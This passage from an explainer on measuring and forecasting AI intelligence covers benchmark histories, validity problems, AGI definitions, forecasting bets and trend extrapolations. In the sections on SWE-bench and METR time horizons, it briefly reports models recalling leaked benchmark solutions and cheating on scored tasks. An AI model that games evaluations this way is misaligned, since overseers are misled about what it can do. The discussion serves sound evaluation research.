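| Benchmark | Early best score | Later score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% (May 2020) | 98% (February 2026) | 69 |
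| SWE-bench Verified | 33% (August 2024) | 80.9% (February 2026) | 18 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (January 2025) | 48.4% (February 2026) | 13 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 11 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 |

Companies have released stronger models since February, so the scores from that month are best read as minimums.

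The two ARC benchmarks come from an attempt to define intelligence before testing for it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that skill at a task doesn't show intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough practice data or build it in by hand. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure is an average over many tasks:

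intelligence = average of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is what the system starts with that helps with the task, and experience is the information it gets from practice. The difficulty of generalising is how much of the solution the practice examples don't explain. If two programs start with the same prior knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, but one needs fifty games and the other five million, the first is far more intelligent by this measure. AlphaGo, which needed a huge number of games, would score poorly beside Lee. Chollet defined these quantities using the length of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general procedure can find, so the formula is useful for designing tests but doesn't produce a number for a real system.

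Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 to test how well a solver adapts to new tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so practising one shouldn't reveal the answer to the next. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. Language models did worse for years. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model reached 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with about 170 times as much computing. Chollet called this a real advance in adapting to new tasks, but not AGI, since o3 still failed some puzzles that people find easy. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent at 52 cents a puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified the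 result.

A high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't quite amount to high intelligence by Chollet's own definition, which concerns how efficiently a system learns new skills. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, and the benchmark doesn't adjust scores for that practice. The cost per puzzle shows how cheaply a trained model runs, not how efficiently it learned.

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 with harder puzzles. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while leading AI systems scored below 5 percent. Eleven months later Google reported 84.6 percent for Gemini 3 Deep Think, and the next month the foundation moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games.

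Humanity's Last Exam is a test of academic knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI collected some 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. They kept a question only if the leading models of the time failed it. This selection lowered the score at launch and made the later rise steeper than it would have been with easier questions included. The 48.4 percent in the table is Google's figure for Gemini 3 Deep Think without search or other tools.

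The research organisation Epoch AI built FrontierMath from unpublished problems whose answers software can check. When Epoch introduced the benchmark in 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected the hardest problems to resist AI for several years at least. Epoch then added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, fourteen months after the tier's launch. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems across the whole benchmark, so the two scores in the table come from different versions. The corrections can't account for most of the rise from 5 percent to nearly 98.

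Tier 4 covers so many specialities that no single mathematician could be expected to solve nearly all of it. AI went from far below an expert to beyond any one expert on this benchmark in little more than a year, but few people would say that it reached human-level intelligence on a particular day during that time.

### Reasons for dropping a test

Tests have lost their standing for four different reasons, and only one of them is the AI effect.

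A program can sometimes pass a test of intelligence by using a shortcut. Deep Blue's use of search in chess is the famous example, but ARC-AGI-1 had the same weakness. Together, the 2020 contestants solved 49 percent of its hidden puzzles by having computers try huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. Nearly half of the puzzles therefore didn't need the flexible reasoning that Chollet wanted to test. ARC-AGI-2 excludes puzzles that this kind of search could solve.

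A test can also have faulty questions, or its answers can leak. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI system receives a description of the problem and the existing code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in August 2024 after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it.

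OpenAI took 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One required a function named "get_annotation", a name not given in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description. A system that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6 percent. The best score was already 80.9 percent, which left little room for legitimate improvement.

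The leaks, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's models, solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required an option that the problem's description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the release notes in which that option appears. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash supplied details of the official fix, including the line numbers.

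OpenAI competes on these scores, so it isn't a neutral auditor, although it published examples that implicate its own model as well as its rivals'. A more important limit is that the audit covered only problems that a model often failed, so it could easily miss tests that accept wrong fixes, even though it was well suited to finding tests that reject correct ones. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited that benchmark too and estimated that about 30 percent of its tasks were broken.

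Even a test with nothing wrong with it can become saturated, which means the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. On a test of 43 problems, one more correct answer adds 2.3 percentage points, so the order of several systems near the top can depend on a single problem. Humanity's Last Exam was created because leading models had passed 90 percent on MMLU, an older test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Saturation justifies building a harder test, but not denying that the systems have the ability the old one measured.

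### When people change the definition

The fourth reason is that people redefine intelligence, or humanity, to leave out what machines can do. The psychologists Santoro and Monin (2023) tested a version of this idea in five studies with 5,111 participants. They first divided human attributes into those people think AI shares, such as using logic or language, and those people consider distinctively human, such as having a personality or beliefs.

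The researchers then split around 800 people into two groups, according to Stanford's business school. One group read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Both groups rated how essential 20 attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive ones, such as personality, morality and relationships.

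The result fits Tesler's explanation that people protect human uniqueness by stressing whatever machines lack. It is weaker evidence that people redefine intelligence, because Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human. Someone can value morality more after reading about AI and still think that solving equations takes intelligence. Participants also gave their ratings after reading a single article, so the ratings show a shift in emphasis but not a lasting change of standards. In a post, SPSP, a society of social psychologists, asks whether people will get used to AI and stop adjusting, or keep finding new differences.

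Interrogators in the 2025 imitation game seem to have already changed what they test for. Turing imagined questions about chess and arithmetic, but most interrogators asked about daily life, feelings and opinions. Jones and Bergen suggest that people now see social intelligence as the hardest human trait for machines to imitate. GPT-4.5 won even when tested this way, though the conversations lasted only five minutes.

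### What a score stands for

All these disputes concern construct validity, which is how far a test measures the ability it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. About half were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, without a clear and agreed definition. Only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. Such tests matter because small differences in score are often due to chance. On 100 questions, a score of 80 percent has a standard error of 4 points, so a model that scores 80 percent may be no better than one that scores 76.

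Unless a test's designers define the ability it is meant to measure, nobody can settle whether a machine that passes has that ability. If a benchmark of "reasoning" consists of school mathematics and its designers haven't defined reasoning, one person can take a high score as proof that AI reasons, another can reply that mathematics was never what they meant, and neither has to change position.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts psychologists' two standard checks of validity to 56 AI benchmarks. Convergent validity means that two tests of the same ability should agree. If two mathematics benchmarks rank the same systems very differently, at least one is measuring something else. Discriminant validity means that a test's scores shouldn't correlate too strongly with an unrelated ability. As a test of intelligence, the imitation game does badly on the first check, since it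 put GPT-4o level with ELIZA, while almost any test of knowledge or reasoning would put them far apart.

### Goalposts and chosen targets

AI enthusiasts accuse sceptics of raising the standard for intelligence each time machines meet it. The blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) describes a typical sceptic, a dinner companion who was impressed by the new language models but insisted that they were clearly not intelligent. The accusation is fair when a sceptic doesn't name a testable ability that the machines lack.

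Some sceptics name no test that a machine could pass. In The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine*, a critic admits to insisting after each new feat that the computer still isn't thinking. The critic relies on Ada Lovelace's remark that an early design for a mechanical computer could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On this view, a new feat only shows that people have found another procedure. The position is consistent, but no result could count against it, so it can't be used to judge a forecast. It also fits modern systems poorly, since AlphaGo's programmers didn't know how to beat Lee Sedol and so couldn't have told it how.

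Bender (2026), a linguist, argues that "artificial intelligence" began as a marketing term that McCarthy and his colleagues used to group diverse problems in a grant proposal. If so, there may be no single thing for a test of AI to measure. That would be a problem for forecasts of "human-level AI", but not for forecasts about a specific task.

Sceptics in turn accuse enthusiasts of choosing tests that machines will pass. Eugene Goostman's invented childhood is the crudest example. Jones and Bergen also tried five prompts and seven models in advance and kept the best combination. That is a sound way to find out whether any machine can pass, but it doesn't measure how well machines usually do. A more general bias comes from the need for automatic marking. Tasks with answers that software can check are also the easiest to train AI on, because the same check can reward the model during training.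 AI may therefore improve faster at these tasks than at work whose quality is hard to judge.

Suspicion can also grow when a company helps pay for a test and then reports its own score on it. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only around the time OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and nobody has shown that it broke that agreement.

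Both charges are sometimes true, and evidence other than the test result can show when. Deep Blue couldn't do anything except play chess, so Hofstadter had a good reason to conclude that chess didn't require general intelligence. He eventually stopped finding such reasons, and by 2023 he was describing AI's progress as terrifying. "Humanity's Last Exam", the paper that introduced the test of that name, said that a high score would show expert-level answers to closed questions but would not by itself indicate AGI. A sceptic who repeats this after a machine gets a high score is keeping to the test's original standard, while an enthusiast who calls the score proof of AGI is changing it.

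## Choosing a measure before the results are in

A forecaster who sees the score before setting the pass mark can usually justify either verdict. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* gives this as the reason to fix a scoring method early, because afterwards it is "usually possible to find a scoring methodology that supports the outcome you prefer". Anyone who forecasts machine intelligence therefore has to settle seven things in advance:

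1. The ability. Doing AI research and answering questions about AI research are different abilities, and a system can be good at one and poor at the other.
2. The tasks that stand for the ability, or a rule for drawing them. If the tasks are public, developers can train on them.
3. The conditions, including time, tools, cost and the number of attempts. A system that solves a problem one time in five has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.
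4. The comparison group. In medicine, it is far easier to match a random adult than a specialist.
5. The pass mark, with a rule for cheating and for results that could be due to chance.
6. The judge, and what the judge may change.
7. The date, and the verdict if nobody has run the test by then.

A definition that sounds clear can leave several of these open. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that people who define AGI as AI that matches humans at most tasks can still disagree about which tasks count and which humans to compare it with.

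### Two questions on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. Both require a single "unified" system to meet four conditions, so a bundle of specialised programs would not count.

| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Who could do all of it | A typical college-educated person, easily | At least some people |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
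| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense decides what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average on MMLU, the test of 57 subjects |
| Problem solving | A score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt |
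| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembling a model Ferrari from instructions |

The Loebner condition has held up worst. The prize was a chatbot contest with easier rules than Turing's from the start. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber recalls in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the first prize committee saw no chance of a program passing the original test, so it restricted the conversations and adjusted the scoring. The contest has since ended without awarding a silver medal. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* closed as "Ambiguous", and the weak AGI question now depends on what a defunct contest would have decided.

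The limit on SAT exams is nearly as awkward. A company that trains a model on much of the public web can't easily show that the training data included fewer than ten of these exams, and it has no commercial reason to remove them.

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said in February 2026 that only the Atari game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, while the rules require one system to do everything. A newer model could probably manage all three. The game is less certain, because AI companies have little to gain from it. On the prediction-market site Manifold, a trader bet no on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of the game and the unified-system rule. Metaculus still listed its question as open in June 2026,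 but that by itself doesn't show whether the game is too hard or nobody has seriously tried.

The outcome of a bet can likewise depend on whether people keep using the chosen measure. The forecaster Matthew Barnett had bet on slow progress across a set of benchmarks. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he said he expected to lose unless something odd happened, such as people no longer publishing results on those benchmarks.

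The rules for the question about the first general system differ between two copies. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* includes both a 90 percent average on MMLU and a minimum of 75 percent in every subject. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* gives only the 90 percent average, so somebody seems to have dropped the minimum after forecasting began. A system that averages 91 percent but scores 60 percent in one subject would pass only under the version without the minimum. There was a case for dropping it, because *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions it examined, and a perfect virologist could fail if the answer key is wrong often enough.

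The model car requirement matters more for a singularity. A system that could do all of an AI company's research but couldn't guide a robot's hands would fail it, even though that system could start the loop Good described.

The question also allows a system's developers, who have the most to gain from a yes, to obtain one without a demonstration. It closes at the first of three events: a direct demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two experts he chooses.

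### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. If Kapor wins, $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded; if he loses, the money will go to the Kurzweil Foundation (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*).

The detailed rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) make the test much harder than the five-minute versions. Three judges each exchange text messages with one computer and three people for two hours per candidate, a total of 24 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. Without the ranking, a computer could pass because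 generous judges called everybody human.

Each session has at least three trials, but the rules still don't say how many the computer must pass. If it has an independent 30 percent chance of fooling each judge, and we ignore the ranking, it fools two or more judges in about 22 percent of trials. It then has a 52 percent chance of doing so in at least one of three trials and a 1 percent chance of doing so in all three.

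The comparison group is also strange. Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines, so the rules exclude anyone with machine-enhanced intelligence, even if the machine is an external computer. Taken literally, that now excludes nearly everyone. Kurzweil and Kapor may change the rules only if the rules prove inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent. A three-person committee runs the test. Each side has one member, and those two choose the third, or the Long Now Foundation does if they can't agree.

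That arrangement is a reasonable way to limit judges' discretion. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* lists Shieber's principles for prizes. One is that the criteria should be absolute, so that the best of a weak field doesn't win by default. Another is that judges should follow the spirit of the rules, which lets them reject a trick but also an unwelcome result. Naming the permitted reasons for a change reduces the risk that they reject a result because they dislike it.

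The bet was still open in 2026. After the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil declined an early victory and complained of "premature announcements", according to Business Insider. GPT-4.5's success in 2025 doesn't settle the bet either, because those conversations lasted five minutes. In October 2025, forecasters on Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil's side an 85 percent chance.

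A newer test shows that a pass mark set in advance can still be too weak. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), Segersven and Henttonen expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, so they preregistered the hypothesis that judges would identify a language model more often than chance. The judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, so the model passed.

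The registration makes the result more credible, because the researchers had predicted the opposite. But 33 decided games are too few. Judges would have needed at least 22 right answers to beat chance on a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, and judges with a true accuracy of 65 percent would reach that number only about half the time. If "no better than chance" is the pass mark, a smaller experiment makes a pass easier. A better test would require enough games to rule out an accuracy above, say, 60 percent.

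### AGI by levels and by parts

The Turing test relies on judges' impressions of intelligence. In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a framework for grading systems directly. It rates performance (how well a system does a task) separately from generality (how many kinds of task it can do). A system at the lowest level, Emerging, performs about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the thresholds for the higher levels. A Competent system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo counts as a narrow system at the Virtuoso level.

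The phrase "most tasks" is vague, so a system's level can be unclear even when its percentiles are known. A system at the 95th percentile on 60 of 100 tasks and the 20th on the rest is an Expert if "most" means more than half, but not even Competent if it means 80. Later papers also disagree about how the framework classified AI systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* reports that it placed systems of about 2024 at Emerging AGI, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a verdict of Competent narrow AI. The first reading is correct, because Morris and colleagues listed ChatGPT under Emerging AGI.

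*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the framework's treatment of generality as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees instead. A more serious objection for a forecast, raised in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), is that the framework has no set procedure for revising its levels or benchmarks, and that the choice of benchmarks remains tied to the company that wrote the framework.

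*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten parts worth 10 points each, with 100 points for AGI. The split follows a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results.

| Part | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
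| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for the separate parts are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and a system with only that defect would still get 90 points. The equal weights are also a choice. If storage counted for 30 points and the other nine parts shared the remaining 70, GPT-5 would score 44.

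The pass mark is stricter than the definition suggests. The sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule; many well-educated adults don't know this and would score below 100 points. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell and colleagues at Google say that existing measures lack robust comparisons with people, and they propose their own framework. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed dataset, and anyone may assess performance on them with the best tests available at the time. This protects the definition from saturation, but two assessors can choose different tests and get different scores.

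### The length of a task

A measure based on time has no maximum score to saturate. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* suggested grading AI by how long its tasks take people. A one-minute AGI would beat people at looking up facts, and a one-day AGI at running scientific experiments or negotiating business deals. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, turned a similar idea into a measurement in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It works in four steps:

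1. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, that take from a few seconds to many hours. It averages the times of successful attempts with a geometric mean, so attempts of one, two and four hours count as two hours. For tasks without timed attempts, METR estimates the length.
2. An AI system attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 1 to near 0 as tasks get longer: p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))). Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for people, and β sets how steeply the curve falls.
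4. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. That length, h, is the 50 percent time horizon.

A horizon of five hours means that the system fails half the time on tasks that take people five hours. The system itself may finish such a task in minutes.

Requiring a higher success rate makes the measured horizon much shorter. In November 2025 METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80 percent horizon of only 27 minutes. On the curve that gives these two estimates, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. Extending the curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, although hardly any tasks are short enough to check that figure. Reliability matters in long projects because a system that had an 80 percent chance of success at each of ten steps, and couldn't repair its mistakes, would finish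 only about one project in nine.

A task's measured length also depends on who is timed doing it. On a few problems from its own software, METR found that hired programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so the same task could count as an hour's work or a full day's.

Cheating had an even larger effect. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The lowest estimate must come from counting those attempts as failures, the middle one from leaving them out, and the highest from counting them as successes. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, which amounts to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger figures depend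 on extending the curve well past the evidence. The 11.3-hour figure is the safest for a forecast about ability, because exploiting a flaw in the scoring doesn't show that a system can do the task. It may be too low, since the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) adds that time horizons measure only how much a system can do once someone has told it to act. Good's loop requires only that ability if people keep giving the instructions, but a claim that AI now directs its own development also requires evidence that it acts without being told.

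### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI combines existing benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch chooses all the values together so that the formula fits the known scores as closely as possible.

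The method can compare models that never took the same test, if other models link them. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one have the same slope. Model A scores 90 percent on the easy benchmark and 10 percent on the hard one, and model B scores 50 percent on the hard one. Model A's odds are 9 to 1 on the easy benchmark and 1 to 9 on the hard one, so they differ by a factor of 81. Model B has even odds on the hard benchmark, so its odds on the easy one are 81 to 1, an expected score of almost 99 percent. When a benchmark saturates, Epoch can add a harder one and keep the scale.

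The formula depends only on differences, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model scoring 170 would be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the score isn't tied to any human level. A forecast that uses the index has to name the edition, because new results can also change older models' scores. The index is good for comparing the pace of progress across years but poor for testing whether AI has reached a human standard. Like any single number, it also hides gaps such as GPT-5's missing memory.

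### One model, two scores

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks. The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so players must discover the controls and the goal by trying things. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two sets of software. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps from earlier moves. Whether a forecast that AI would pass 90 percent in 2026 was correct therefore depended on which software counted, and a forecaster could easily have left that unspecified.

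The foundation uses the 62.7 percent score to compare models, which is fair because every model then gets the same help. The 99.9 percent score seems a better guide to what AI can do in practice, because people who use the model can use those features too. The higher score would be misleading if engineers had built knowledge of the games into the software, but general help with memory is more like letting a person take notes.

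### A specimen criterion

A forecast about an intelligence explosion should be based on a test of skill at AI research, because Good's loop depends on that skill. The example below uses projects of about a week, which keeps the amount of human work manageable. Sixty of them take around 1,800 hours, less than the roughly 2,500 hours that people worked for METR's original study. A system only as good as the researchers would win 37 or more of 60 comparisons about one time in twenty, so the pass mark is 37 wins. Passing would show that the system has the skill, but not how much faster AI would then improve.

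*Forecast: by 31 December 2029, one AI system will do week-long AI research projects better than experienced researchers. A panel of three will decide by a single test.*

1. The system must take a written research question and return working code, results and a short report, without human help.
2. The panel commissions 90 unpublished projects, 30 each on training methods, on cheaper ways to run AI systems and on ways to find their faults. Each must take an experienced researcher between 20 and 40 hours in a trial run. On 1 October 2029 the panel draws 20 from each field by lot.
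3. The developer chooses the software around the model and hands over the complete system by 30 September 2029. The system gets one attempt at each project, with the same instructions, data, computers and web access as the researchers. Running it may cost no more than a researcher's pay for the project.
4. Sixty researchers who have at least three years of paid experience in the relevant field, and who have not seen the projects, do one project each. They have 40 hours and may not use generative AI or help from other people.
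5. For each project, three specialists who don't know who produced which result choose the better one by majority vote. If the system breaks the written rules to get a result, for example by reading the assessors' files, it loses that comparison. The system passes if it wins at least 37 of the 60 comparisons, including at least 9 of the 20 in each field.
6. The forecaster and a named sceptic each appoint one member of the panel, and those two choose the third. If they can't agree within a month, the president of the Association for Computing Machinery chooses. The panel may replace a leaked or faulty project by lot before it sees any result for that project. It may change nothing else.
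7. Both sides pay for the test in advance, and the panel publishes every result and verdict by 31 December 2029. If it has not completed a valid test by then, the forecast is void, and neither side may claim to have been right.

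## Building a forecast from a trend

Once a forecaster has chosen a test, the simplest way to put a date on it is to extend a trend. This takes three steps: pick a quantity that people have measured for years, fit a curve to it, and name the level that marks the event. If the quantity doubles at regular intervals, the forecast is

date = today + d × log₂(L/x)

where x is the quantity's present value, d the doubling time and L the level. With x at 1, L at 1,000 and a doubling every year, the event is ten years away.

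We can measure x and estimate d from past growth, as long as that growth continues. Nobody can measure L, because the event hasn't happened yet. Because the forecast depends on the logarithm of L, setting L ten times too low makes the date only 3.3 doubling times too early. But the proposed levels for human-level AI or a singularity differ by factors of millions or more, so L is usually the most uncertain of the three numbers.

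### Moravec and the retina

Hans Moravec thought AI improved about as fast as the computers available to researchers, so he asked when a cheap computer would match the brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started with the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second. Computers were then doubling in power every year, and at that rate a $1,000 machine would reach that speed in the 2020s.

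Moravec's forecast depended as much on the price of the machine as on his estimate of the brain's computing power. He expected the largest supercomputers to have enough power to match the brain within a decade, but he doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what a person could do. Requiring a $1,000 machine moved his forecast from about 2008 to the 2020s.

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain also kept rising. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls an early 1970s estimate of 10¹² operations a second, based on a count of the brain's switching operations. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he based the estimate on the retina and got 10¹³, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. By 1998 he was looking for 10¹⁴ from a $1,000 computer, yet the expected date hardly moved because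 the cost of computing had started to fall faster.

Moravec's estimate rose between the two books because he scaled up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. By the neuron counts in the 1998 paper, the brain is only 1,000 times the retina. Scaling by volume gives an answer a hundred times larger, which delays the forecast by nearly seven years at one doubling a year. Moravec checked the larger figure against Deep Blue, whose chess chips did the work of a computer with a thirtieth of that power. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that share, so the agreement is weak evidence. Even a correct figure would only help predict when the hardware will be powerful enough, and somebody would still have to write the software.

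### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next. In his model, computing power per dollar is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then let spending on computers grow exponentially as well, so that the growth rate itself rises exponentially. His fit to the data of the twentieth century was

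calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

He estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's estimate. The table shows the dates he drew from this one curve.

| Level | Calculations per second | Price | Date |
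|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2023 |
| One human brain | 2 × 10¹⁶ | one cent | 2037 |
| All human brains | 2 × 10²⁶ | $1,000 | 2049 |
| All human brains | 2 × 10²⁶ | one cent | 2059 |

The dates span 36 years, although the data and the curve stay the same. Kurzweil anticipated this objection and argued that even errors of several orders of magnitude shift a date by relatively few years. That holds on his curve, where a brain a thousand times more powerful than estimated would delay the first date by only eight or nine years. If computing power doubled every two and a half years instead, the same error would delay it by 25 years.

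Kurzweil gave his date for the singularity four years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. In the early 2030s, $1,000 should buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and the world should spend about $10¹² a year on computing. That is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers would add 10²⁶ calculations a second, about the capacity of all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone should buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, and a year's new computers would add a billion times human capacity. Kurzweil chose 2045 because he thought the second level would transform human life deeply enough to count as the singularity and the first would not.

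As AI Impacts points out, Kurzweil doesn't explain why a billion is the right multiple. If he had chosen parity instead, the same argument would have put the singularity in the early 2030s. His calculation also requires about 30 doublings in 12 to 14 years, or about one every five months, but he had measured one a year in 2001.

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, is based even less on a formula. He assumed that software would arrive along with the hardware because brain scans and databases of their results were improving exponentially. AI Impacts points out that he never converted this trend into a number of years. A yearly doubling of scan data can't be turned into a date without knowing how much data is enough. Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 book.

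### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on the computing needed to train a system like a brain, rather than the computing a brain does. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. GPT-3, the largest language model at the time, had taken about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Cotra projected how fast that number would grow as companies spent more, chips became cheaper and better algorithms achieved more with each operation.

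To estimate the level, she averaged several "biological anchors", weighted by plausibility. Some assumed a network comparable to a human brain that had to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Another counted all the computation done by animal brains over evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that her forecast gave transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, with a median around 2050.

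Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, put the probability of transformative AI at 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her median moved to about 2040, partly because progress had been faster than she expected and partly because she used a less demanding definition of transformative. In March 2026, by then at METR, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the software engineering forecasts she had made that January already felt much too conservative.

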